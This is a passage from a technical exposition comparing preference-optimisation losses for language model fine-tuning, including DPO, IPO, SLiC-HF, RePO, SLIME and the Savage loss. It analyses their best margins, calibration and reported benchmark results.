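Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF may be less affected by the same problem. Its reward model has the same infinite optimum on one-label pairs, but in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits. The reward differences therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

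Shared parameters can provide some of this protection. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 100 similar pairs and has to give them all the same margin. Each pair has one label, and 80 labels favour the first response while 20 favour the second. The total loss on the group is 100 · C(0.8, u), and the best margin is again 1.39. No pair needs a second label, because the labels disagree across pairs. The protection fails if the network can distinguish the pairs well enough to memorise each label, and a network with billions of parameters often can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also shows that sharing can do harm, using an example with three responses and a single adjustable parameter. In that example, DPO reverses a preference and lowers the expected reward when one of the pairs is much more frequent than the others.

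The most direct protection is to record disagreement between raters. If five raters compare the same two responses and split four to one, keeping all five votes makes the best margin 1.39. Reducing the votes to a majority label makes it infinite, as it would for a three-to-two split. Chen and colleagues distinguish a single recorded preference from a truly unanimous one. An infinite ratio is correct for a unanimous preference, but a single label calls for a better estimate of η. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, provides a crude estimate without more raters.

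### A positive margin with the wrong preference

The second objection applies even when η is known exactly. A positive margin means only that the policy has moved towards the preferred response. Write δ(π) = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) for the log-odds that a policy gives the preferred response against the rejected one, so that u = β(δ(π) − δ(π_ref)). At DPO's best margin,

δ(π) = δ(π_ref) + u*/β

and if δ(π_ref) is negative enough, the sum is still negative.

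In the first worked example, δ(π_ref) = −50 − (−44) = −6. If β = 0.1 and 60 per cent of raters prefer y_w, the policy that exactly minimises the conditional risk raises the log-odds by 4.05, to −1.95, and still makes the rejected response 7 times as likely as the preferred one. If 70 per cent prefer y_w, the shift is 8.47, and the preferred response becomes 12 times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.5 and the same 70 per cent, the shift is only 1.69, and the rejected response is still 74 times as likely as the preferred one.

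Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a theorem on this observation. Let r* be the true reward in the Bradley–Terry model. They state that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

δ(π_ref) > −(r*(y_w) − r*(y_l))/β

for every pair in the data. The condition is the same as requiring the RLHF-optimal policy to make the preferred response the more likely one. In terms of preference probabilities it reads η > σ(−βδ(π_ref)), which in the example means more than 65 per cent agreement at β = 0.1 and more than 95 per cent at β = 0.5. Where the condition fails, Yang and colleagues argue, RLHF settles on a policy that prefers the rejected response, while DPO keeps pushing the margin upwards without limit.

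To show that DPO and RLHF differ, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF-optimal policy, raise its margin on a pair that violates the inequality and note that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the label that favours y_w, which sets η = 1. A larger margin then lowers the loss on every pair, including those that satisfy the inequality, so the same argument would show that the methods differ on every pair. If both labels are weighted by their Bradley–Terry frequencies, DPO's best margin is log(η/(1 − η)) = r*(y_w) − r*(y_l). Its policy then has exactly the same log-odds as the RLHF-optimal policy, whether or not these are positive. The equivalence theorem for GPO losses implies the same agreement whenever a minimiser exists, and Azar and colleagues prove the logistic case separately. Neither proof needs the Bradley–Terry model. The inequality is therefore better read as the condition under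 which the optimum shared by DPO and RLHF ranks the preferred response first.

That condition may often fail. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 per cent of pairs in a standard dataset violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The log-odds δ(π_ref) had a standard deviation of 47, while the correction (r*(y_w) − r*(y_l))/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, at which raters would choose the preferred response just 50.5 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry. The rewards were probably on a different scale from log-odds. If a typical pair had η = 0.9, the correction would be 22, and the share of violations would fall to roughly 28 per cent, assuming that δ(π_ref) is normally distributed. Length also contributes to violations, because a longer response has a lower total log-probability whatever its quality, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred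 responses tend to be longer.

Actual training corrects even fewer of these rankings than the optimum would. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when its DPO loss is log(1 + e^(βδ(π_ref))) or below. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.44 for a pair with δ(π_ref) = −6, but to 0.009 for a pair with δ(π_ref) = −47. When their Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly.

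Yang and colleagues propose a modified loss, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts a positive amount from the margin so that the policy has to move further. To test it, they fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses to produce deliberately bad reference policies, then trained from those references on correctly labelled pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model, DPO won 15 to 17 per cent of comparisons after adjustment for length, and CPO won 24 to 28 per cent. With the ordinary reference, DPO won 25.1 per cent and CPO won 26.6 per cent. These results suggest that DPO depends heavily on a good reference, but they do not test whether DPO departs from RLHF, since the comparison included no RLHF model.

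A further experiment by Yang and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced every negative δ(π_ref) in the DPO loss with zero, which removes the problem they describe. The resulting model won 24 per cent of comparisons, while CPO won 34 per cent, so most of CPO's advantage over that model must come from something else.

It is also unclear whether a policy should rank every pair correctly by raw probability. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of generated responses improved together early in training. Once the policy had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the policy's own responses won fewer comparisons.

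## The squared loss in IPO and the hinge loss in SLiC

DPO's best margin is the log-odds of the preference, which grows without limit as raters approach agreement. The squared loss in IPO and the hinge loss in SLiC both have finite best margins. With the squared loss, the best margin equals the majority's lead, so a strong preference still moves the policy further than a weak one. With the hinge loss, the best margin depends only on which response the majority prefers.

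### Maximising the win rate

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let μ be the distribution from which the responses in the dataset come, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, which is η for that pair. For some non-decreasing function Ψ, the problem is to

maximise over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

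where y comes from π and y′ from μ. The constant τ has the role that β has in RLHF.

If Ψ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) is the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Its average over y′ is r(y) minus a constant, so the objective reduces to that of RLHF, which is also DPO's. But log-odds are unbounded, so unanimous labels can outweigh any KL penalty. Azar and colleagues therefore choose the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which gives IPO its name.

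The reward of a response is then its win rate p(y ≻ μ), the probability that a rater prefers it to a random response from μ. The solution of the KL-regularised problem has the same form as before:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

so for any two responses the best log-ratio difference is

ρ = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so ρ cannot exceed 1/τ even if the raters always agree. Suppose there are only two responses, raters always prefer y_1, and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. A response wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the win rates against μ are ¾ for y_1 and ¼ for y_2, and ρ = 0.5/τ. The best policy gives y_1 a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 62 per cent for τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent for τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives y_1 a probability of 100 per cent in both cases.

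### From the objective to a regression

A developer could estimate the win rates with a separate model and then maximise them by reinforcement learning. To avoid both steps, Azar and colleagues treat the optimality condition as a set of equations, one per pair, and minimise the squared error

E[(ρ − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ)²]

over pairs from μ. The error is zero at π*, and π* is the only minimiser as long as μ and the policies cover the same responses. If μ omits some responses, their probabilities remain undetermined.

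The win rates are still unknown. A dataset contains only labels, I = 1 if the rater preferred y and I = 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues put the label in place of the difference in win rates:

E[(ρ − I/τ)²]

This looks like a mistake, because the average label on a pair is η, not a difference in win rates. The two expressions nevertheless have the same minimiser if y and y′ are independent draws from μ. To see this, write a(y) = log π(y)/π_ref(y), so that ρ = a(y) − a(y′), and write q(y) = p(y ≻ μ). Expanding the squares produces the same ρ² term in both expressions and some terms without π, so only the products of ρ with the target matter. With the label, the product averages to

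E[ρI] = E[a(y)q(y)] − E[a(y′)(1 − q(y′))] = E[a(y)(2q(y) − 1)]

With the win rates, it averages to

E[ρ(q(y) − q(y′))] = 2E[a(y)q(y)] − 2E[a(y)]E[q(y)]

which is the same number, because a random response from μ beats another one half the time and so E[q(y)] = ½.

Each recorded preference supplies two data points, one for each order of the responses. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the log-ratio difference is ρ. With the rejected response first, they are 0 and −ρ. The average of the two squared errors is

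½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))². Setting β = 2τ and u = βρ turns it into

(ρ − 1/(2τ))² = (u − 1)²/β²

This is the squared loss from the table of losses, up to a constant factor.

In the form (u − 1)², β is twice the coefficient of the KL penalty, which makes published settings easy to misread. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βρ − ½)², where β is the KL coefficient itself. With β = 0.1, the minimum is at ρ = 5 in the survey's form and at ρ = 10 in (u − 1)².

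### The best margin is the majority's lead

The conditional risk of the squared loss is

C(η, u) = η(u − 1)² + (1 − η)(u + 1)² = (u − (2η − 1))² + 4η(1 − η)

so the best margin is u* = 2η − 1 and the minimum is H(η) = 4η(1 − η). The best margin is the share of raters who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. It is 0.2 for a 60 per cent majority and 1 for a unanimous one.

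The squared loss is proper, and inverting the link gives η = (1 + u)/2, which is a valid probability only when the margin u is between −1 and 1. A policy can produce margins outside that range.

For the squared loss, the excess risk is the squared distance between the margin and its best value. A margin with the wrong sign is at least |2η − 1| from that value, so the excess ranking error is at most the square root of the excess risk. If the risk is within 0.02 of its minimum, the excess ranking error is at most 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the logistic loss.

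Having only one label per pair distorts the margin less in IPO than in DPO. If 80 per cent of raters would prefer y_1, the best margin is 0.6. A single label puts the minimum at 1 four times in five and at −1 otherwise, so the minimum is always wrong, but by a finite amount. The errors also cancel when a network gives many such pairs the same margin, since the individual targets average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

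On their toy problem with three ranked responses, Azar and colleagues found that IPO, unlike DPO, stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. This is consistent with the formula for π*. With win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, the formula gives the top response a probability of 45 per cent at τ = 1 and 96 per cent at τ = 0.1. The margin of the first response over the last is 2 × (5/6 − 1/6) ≈ 1.33. This is above the target of 1 for a preference that holds with certainty, because the margin must equal the sum of the first response's margin over the second and the second's margin over the last.

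### Average win rates as a compromise

In terms of the margin, the optimality condition reads

u = 2[p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]

This explains why the squared loss ranked B above A in the example where 60 per cent prefer A to B, 90 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer A to C. With μ uniform, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.567, 0.600 and 0.333. Comparing A with B twice as often put A first again. This corresponds to a μ of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, which gives A a win rate of 0.56 and B 0.54. IPO's ranking therefore depends on which opponents the dataset contains.

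The advantage of this compromise is that it optimises a definite objective even when no scores fit every pair. The reference policy is a candidate in the maximisation and has no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's win rate against μ must be at least as high as the reference policy's. The average true reward has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, minimising the squared loss raised the win rate against uniformly chosen opponents from 0.578 to 0.589 but reduced the average true reward from 1.47 to 1.34.

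IPO's derivation does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but the policy still has one score per response. Wills and colleagues note that their triangle test applies to any method that uses score differences. For the squared loss, the test requires the value of 2η − 1 for A over C to equal the sum of the values for A over B and B over C, which generally fails when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For example, if the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the preference probabilities are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. The values of 2η − 1 are then 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, but the first two sum to 0.92. IPO would still rank the responses correctly, because under Bradley–Terry a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any μ.

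Azar and colleagues also compared the two methods on four responses with partly cyclic preferences. Response y_4 beats each of the others in 75 per cent of comparisons. Response y_1 beats y_2 in 99 per cent but loses to y_3 and y_4 in 75 per cent. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y_4 and DPO favoured y_1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99 per cent preference, which has very large log-odds. But when all pairs are equally frequent, the exact minimiser of the logistic loss also ranks responses by the sum of their win probabilities. This sum is 2.25 for y_4 and 1.49 for y_1, so DPO's optimum puts y_4 first too. The reported difference must have another cause, such as the way they sampled the pairs or incomplete training.

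The win-rate formula also assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, which is usually false when a developer chooses the pairs deliberately. Suppose raters in the example above compare only A with B and B with C. The squared loss then fits both pairs exactly, with margins of 0.2 and 0.8, so the margin of A over C is their sum, 1. A margin of 1 is the target for a unanimous preference, but only 60 per cent of raters prefer A to C.

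The current policy can also generate the opponents, an approach Calandriello and colleagues used in 2024. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), they showed that minimising the IPO loss on such data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats, through self-play. The opponents then improve along with the policy, whereas in the original method the win rate is against a fixed set of opponents.

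### SLiC as its developers defined it

SLiC began as a method for summarisation and similar tasks, without human preferences. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, observed that a model trained on one target text per input often gives higher probability to worse outputs. They sampled several outputs, ranked them by similarity to the target text, and trained the model to give the more similar output in each pair a higher probability. "Calibration" here means getting this order right, not classification calibration. Of the four losses they tried, a hinge on pairs worked best. It improved an average of word-overlap scores by 4.3 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 per cent for the others.

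Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

max(0, c − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_t)

The first term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by c, which is set to 1. The second is an ordinary supervised term that raises the probability of a target text y_t, either a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. This keeps the model close to its starting point without the second copy of the model in memory that a KL penalty would require.

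Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Before SLiC-HF, a separate ranking model rated the fine-tuned model's summaries above human-written ones 45 per cent of the time. SLiC-HF raised this to 83 per cent with existing human comparisons as training data, and to 86 per cent with the model's own samples, labelled by the ranking model. With the existing comparisons, the summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so the result depended on choosing a good checkpoint. Human raters preferred the best SLiC-HF model to a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model in 66 per cent of comparisons, but its summaries were slightly longer, and the two models performed similarly after adjustment for length.

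### Adding a reference policy to the hinge

The first term of SLiC-HF contains no reference probabilities, so it is not a function of the margin u. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced a version with reference probabilities, max(0, 1 − u), as an improvement on SLiC. They describe it as the counterpart of DPO for support vector machines, the classifiers for which the hinge loss is best known. The GPO framework of Tang and colleagues includes this version.

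The two versions can treat the same pair very differently. In the earlier worked example, the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability 6 lower than the rejected one, so the difference starts at −6. The raw hinge with c = 1 reaches zero when the policy has raised the difference by 7, to +1. The reference-based hinge reaches zero after a rise of 1/β, which takes the difference to +4 for β = 0.1 but only to −5 for β = 1. If the difference starts at +6 instead, the raw hinge is already zero and the pair has no effect, whereas the reference-based hinge still reaches zero only after a rise of 1/β.

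The raw hinge therefore avoids one objection to DPO, because the preferred response is the more likely one when the loss reaches zero. However, it is more sensitive to length, since training must make up the whole of a longer preferred response's lower total log-probability. The reference-based hinge largely cancels this effect, because length lowers the log-probability under both policies.

Liu and colleagues compared the logistic loss, the reference-based hinge and the raw hinge on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. A larger language model judged the outputs against target texts, with these win rates:

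| Loss | Summaries, existing comparisons | Summaries, new samples | Dialogue, existing comparisons | Dialogue, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 67.7% | 71.9% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Reference-based hinge | 66.6% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Raw hinge | 60.5% | 69.3% | 15.7% | 32.6% |

A reward model labelled the new samples, which approximate draws from the optimal policy. On dialogue, changing the data matters far more than choosing between the logistic loss and the reference-based hinge, and human raters found no clear difference between those two losses. The raw hinge did worst throughout, but it differs from the original SLiC in more than the missing reference. Liu and colleagues dropped the supervised term, which had not helped significantly in their tests, and their default setting corresponds to c = 20, whereas Zhao and colleagues used c = 1.

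### The hinge learns the order and loses the strength

For margins between −1 and 1, both parts of the hinge's conditional risk are active:

C(η, u) = η(1 − u) + (1 − η)(1 + u) = 1 − (2η − 1)u

This is a straight line. When η > ½ it falls until u = 1. Beyond that point only the raters who disagree contribute, and the risk rises with slope 1 − η. The best margin is therefore u* = 1 when η > ½ and u* = −1 when η < ½, which is the sign of 2η − 1. Substituting it gives

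H(η) = 2 · min(η, 1 − η)

The minimum conditional risk of the hinge loss is exactly twice that of the 0-1 loss. Every margin between −1 and 1 minimises the hinge risk when η = ½, and every margin of 1 or more does so when η = 1. On a unanimous pair, the hinge loss therefore stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, but unlike the squared loss, it does not reduce a margin that is too large.

The minimiser does not depend on the size of the majority, but a partly trained policy may still reflect it. The risk has slope −(2η − 1) between −1 and 1, so margins move faster for pairs with stronger preferences. If margins start at 0 and move in proportion to this slope, a pair with η = 0.6 has reached only 0.22 when a pair with η = 0.95 reaches 1. The difference disappears with more training.

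When three responses have a strict order, no scores can give every pair the hinge loss's best margin of 1, because if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C. In the example with majorities of 60, 90 and 60 per cent, if the pairs are equally frequent, the hinge risk is lowest when A and B have equal scores and C scores 1 below them. The policy then shows no preference between A and B, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A.

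The next table compares the three losses on a close pair and a clear one. The last two columns give the factor by which the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response when β = 0.1.

| Loss | u*, η = 0.6 | u*, η = 0.95 | H(0.6) | H(0.95) | Change in odds, η = 0.6 | Change in odds, η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0.67 | 0.20 | × 58 | × 6 · 10^12 |
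| Squared (IPO) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.19 | × 7.4 | × 8,100 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | × 22,000 | × 22,000 |

Using the same β for all three losses exaggerates some of their differences. When η is close to ½, the log-odds are about twice 2η − 1, so halving β for IPO brings it close to DPO on close pairs. With β = 0.05 for IPO and 0.1 for DPO, the best log-ratio differences are nearly equal on the close pair (4 for IPO and 4.1 for DPO), but IPO's is smaller on the clear pair (18 against 29). Raising β to 0.25 for the hinge loss gives a best difference of 4 on both pairs.

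### RePO and SLIME

Two recent methods keep the hinge but apply it to a different quantity. Both use M, the difference in average log-probability per token:

M = log π(y_w)/|y_w| − log π(y_l)/|y_l|

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Averaging removes the direct penalty on long responses, and neither method has a reference policy.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use the loss

max(0, γ − M)

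with a single constant γ between 0 and 1. The name stands for ReLU-based preference optimisation, after the function max(0, x), which the field calls a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A value of γ = 0.4 is less modest than it looks. If both responses have 200 tokens, the loss reaches zero only when their total log-probabilities differ by 80.

RePO simplifies SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a 2024 method that applies the logistic loss to β(M − γ). Divided by β, the SimPO loss approaches the RePO loss as β grows, because the rounded corner of the logistic curve becomes sharp. Wu and colleagues found that SimPO improved as they raised β from 1 to 10, which supports the simplification.

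Wu and colleagues also argue that RePO inherits the optimality of the 0-1 loss. On an interval from −a to b, the function max(0, −x)/a is the largest convex function that never exceeds the 0-1 loss, and the two have the same minimisers. This argument covers a single label but not raters who disagree. With γ = 0, the conditional risk is η · max(0, −M) + (1 − η) · max(0, M), which is lowest at M = 0 for every η strictly between 0 and 1. Because the loss has its corner at zero, it fails the test of Bartlett and colleagues and does not recover the majority's choice. A positive γ moves the corner away from zero and restores calibration, but the theorem does not cover that loss.

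The experiments are more persuasive. On AlpacaEval 2, with adjustment for length, RePO had the highest win rate in all four settings that Wu and colleagues tried:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, better reward labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
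| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

Wu and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, and DPO still beat IPO in three of the four columns, so a finite target on every pair does not by itself produce a better language model. DPO beat SLiC-HF in three columns too. RePO also uses a hinge but came first, so the quantity inside the hinge evidently matters a great deal.

A further test applied the hinge to DPO's own log-ratio difference, so that only the shape of the loss changed. The win rate rose from 48.2 to 50.3 per cent for Llama 3 with the better labels and from 70.4 to 73.8 per cent for Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to the hinge ignoring pairs already past the threshold. In one RePO run, the share of these pairs rose from 48 to 58 per cent between steps 200 and 400. Performance first improved and then declined as the threshold γ increased, so γ needs careful tuning.

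They also tried a hybrid, RePO++, that weights pairs below the threshold as the logistic loss does and ignores the rest. It beat the plain hinge in six of the twelve comparisons they report, though they say it is superior in most cases.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, multiply a hinge by a sigmoid:

max(0, m_h − M) · σ(−κ(M − m_s))

The defaults are m_h = 1.5, m_s = 1 and κ = 2.5. The hinge sets a hard limit at 1.5, where the loss becomes zero, and the sigmoid reduces the loss as M approaches that limit.

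The product is unbounded even though the sigmoid is bounded. When M is very negative, the sigmoid is almost exactly 1 and the loss is almost exactly 1.5 − M. The loss is 1.39 at M = 0, 6.5 at M = −5 and 11.5 at M = −10. The sigmoid changes the loss mainly near the threshold, where it restores some information about the strength of a preference. With the default settings, the M that minimises the conditional risk of this term is about 1.1 for η = 0.6. It reaches the limit of 1.5 when η is about 0.82 and stays there for higher η, so the term does not distinguish a majority of 85 per cent from one of 99 per cent.

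SLIME adds two terms. One raises the probability of the preferred response, much as SLiC's supervised term can. The other penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected response, since that response may still contain good grammar and valid reasoning. Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. SLIME scored higher than DPO and SimPO on all three in MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades answers out of ten. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, SLIME came first for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but DPO led for Llama3.2-3B by 11.1 to 9.7.

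Little of this improvement comes from the sigmoid. On Gemma3-4B, removing the term for the preferred response lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the sigmoid lowered it to 5.80, and removing the hinge to 5.90. All the runs used one dataset and one random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

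## Bounded losses: sigmoid, ramp and Savage

The sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses never exceed 1, so a single misranked pair adds at most 1 to the total loss, but none of the three is convex. The Savage loss has the same best margin as DPO, while the best margin for the sigmoid and ramp losses does not depend on how strongly raters prefer the winner.

### Why a bounded loss cannot be convex

Suppose ℓ is convex and falls between two margins a < b, with average slope −s. In a convex function slopes never decrease from left to right, so between any margin u < a and a itself the average slope is −s or steeper. Hence

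ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(a) + s(a − u)

and the right side grows without limit as u goes to −∞. If ℓ rises between a and b instead, the mirror image of this argument shows that it grows without limit to the right. A convex function on the whole line is therefore either constant or unbounded.

A preference loss needs an upper bound only as the margin u goes to −∞. By the same argument, a convex function with that bound, such as e^u, can never decrease as u increases, so minimising it would never favour the preferred response.

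The Savage loss is convex only for u > −log 2 ≈ −0.69, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex. It is almost exactly 1 at u = −10 and 0.25 at u = 0, so the straight line between those points passes through 0.62 at u = −5. The loss there is 0.987, but a convex function would not rise above the line.

The test of Bartlett and colleagues for classification calibration, a negative slope at zero, assumes convexity. A similar test works for any loss that never increases. For η > ½ and a negative margin u,

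C(η, u) − C(η, −u) = (2η − 1)(ℓ(u) − ℓ(−u)) ≥ 0

so a margin with the wrong sign is never better than its mirror image. If also ℓ′(0) < 0, the difference is strictly positive, and some small positive margin has lower risk than a margin of zero. The loss is then calibrated. The slopes at zero are −¼ for the sigmoid and Savage losses and −½ for the ramp loss, so all three pass. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove the result for symmetric losses.

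### The sigmoid loss: no finite best margin

Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the conditional risk of the sigmoid loss is

C(η, u) = η(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − η)σ(u) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(u)

When η > ½, the factor 1 − 2η is negative, so the risk keeps falling as the margin grows and the best margin is infinite. DPO's best margin is infinite only on unanimous pairs. If 51 per cent of raters prefer the first response, DPO's best margin is 0.04, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds by about 1.5. The sigmoid loss has no finite best margin on the same pair, but a larger margin reduces the risk very little, from 0.500 at u = 0 to 0.491 at u = 3, and never below 0.490.

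Under the sigmoid loss, the best margin is infinite whenever a majority of raters prefers one response, so shared parameters and recorded disagreement between raters do not keep margins finite, as they can in DPO. Held-out loss does not show when to stop training either. If all margins have size m and agree with 80 per cent of held-out labels, the average held-out loss is 0.8 − 0.6σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. The main remaining limit on the margins is training time, since the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

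The sigmoid loss tracks the ranking error closely. Its minimum risk is H(η) = min(η, 1 − η), the same as for the 0-1 loss, and its lowest risk for a margin of zero or the wrong sign is ½. These differ by |2η − 1|/2, so the excess ranking error is at most twice the excess risk. If the risk is within 0.02 of its minimum, the excess ranking error is at most 0.04, compared with a bound of 0.20 for the logistic loss.

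### The ramp loss: any margin of at least 1

Between −1 and 1, the ramp loss is half the hinge loss, and its conditional risk is a straight line:

C(η, u) = ½ − ½(2η − 1)u

Beyond u = 1, the hinge risk rises again, but the ramp risk stays at 1 − η because the penalty for the raters who disagree has already reached its ceiling of 1. Every margin of 1 or more is therefore optimal when η > ½.

The gradient of the ramp loss vanishes at a margin of 1, so the loss does not push a margin that starts at zero any further. In this respect it is safer than the sigmoid loss. When a pair is trained by itself, its margin ends at about 1 whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. At β = 0.1, this is a log-ratio difference of 10.

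The flat region also lets the ramp loss fit a whole ranking. In the earlier example with majorities of 60, 90 and 60 per cent, which the squared, logistic and hinge losses could not fit, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C minimise the ramp loss on all three pairs at once. Spacing the scores at least 1 apart works for any finite list of responses in a strict order that agrees with the majorities. The ramp loss therefore has the exact minimiser that the policy-improvement theorem of Nishimori and colleagues assumes.

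### The Savage loss: the same target as DPO

Let p = σ(u), the probability that DPO's formula assigns to a win for y_1 at margin u. The Savage loss is (1 − p)² if the rater prefers y_1 and p² if the rater prefers y_2. Meteorologists have scored probability forecasts with these squared penalties since 1950, under the name Brier score. The conditional risk is

C(η, u) = η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

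The conditional risk of the Savage loss is lowest when p = η, so the best margin is u* = log(η/(1 − η)) and the minimum risk is H(η) = η(1 − η). This margin is the log-odds of the preference, as with the logistic loss, so the Savage loss is proper as well as bounded. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one score per response can produce all the best margins, as it can for DPO.

The Savage and logistic losses differ in how fast the excess risk grows as the margin falls further below its target. For a pair with η = 0.9, lowering the margin from −5 to −10 raises the excess risk from 0.80 to 0.81 under the Savage loss and from 4.2 to 8.7 under the logistic loss.

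The Savage loss does not remove Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO, because its best margin is still infinite when η = 1.

### Symmetry rules out properness

Since the Savage loss is proper, the ceiling cannot be what prevents the sigmoid and ramp losses from revealing η. The obstacle, as the balance equation indicated, is their symmetry. If ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = K at every u, replacing ℓ(−u) with K − ℓ(u) gives

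C(η, u) = (2η − 1)ℓ(u) + (1 − η)K

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is constant, then for η > ½ the conditional risk is a positive multiple of ℓ(u) plus a constant. Any margin that minimises ℓ therefore minimises the risk for every such η, so no link can recover η from it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues state this as a theorem about all calibrated symmetric losses. The Savage loss is not symmetric, because ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is ½ at u = 0 and approaches 1 far from zero.

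An unbounded loss can fail in the same way. The unhinged loss, 1 − u, is the hinge loss without its corner. It is convex and symmetric, and when η > ½ its conditional risk, 1 − (2η − 1)u, decreases without bound as u grows. A non-negative symmetric loss cannot exceed K, the constant value of ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u), so it cannot be convex unless it is constant. The unhinged loss can be convex only because it takes negative values. Symmetry loses information, but it is still attractive because randomly flipped labels leave the minimiser unchanged.

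### Choosing the minimum risk first

A designer of losses normally picks ℓ and then works out its best margin and minimum risk. In 2008, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos reversed the order, building on Leonard Savage's work on probability forecasts, and named the resulting loss after him. They start from a strictly concave minimum risk H, with H(η) = H(1 − η), and a link that turns each margin u into a probability p and −u into 1 − p. The loss is then

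ℓ(u) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

The tangents to H, plotted against η, show why this works. The tangent at p has height ℓ(u) at η = 1 and ℓ(−u) at η = 0. At any η in between, its height is the average of the two with weights η and 1 − η, which is the conditional risk. Because H is strictly concave, the tangent lies above the curve except where it touches, so for a given η the risk is lowest when p = η. The argument does not require ℓ to be convex.

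The formula also determines which proper losses are bounded above when the link covers the whole real line. As u goes to −∞, p goes to 0 and the loss approaches H(0) + H′(0), which is finite only if H has a finite slope at zero. The slope is infinite for the logistic loss, where H is the binary entropy, and for the exponential loss, where H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). For the Savage loss, H(η) = η(1 − η) has slope 1 at zero, so the loss is bounded above by 1.

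For the Savage loss, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos took the minimum risk η(1 − η) from least squares because, up to scale, it is the closest approximation to the minimum risk of the 0-1 loss that avoids the hinge's corner. They chose the logistic link because it had made an earlier classification algorithm less sensitive to outliers. Combining the same minimum risk with the linear link p = (1 + u)/2 gives (1 − u)²/4, which is IPO's loss up to a constant factor. IPO and the Savage loss therefore differ only in how they convert margins into probabilities. The linear link makes IPO's loss convex and unbounded, while the sigmoid makes the Savage loss bounded. *Composite Binary Losses* (2010) determines in general which combinations of minimum risk and link give convex losses, and proves that no convex proper loss is robust to mislabelled data.

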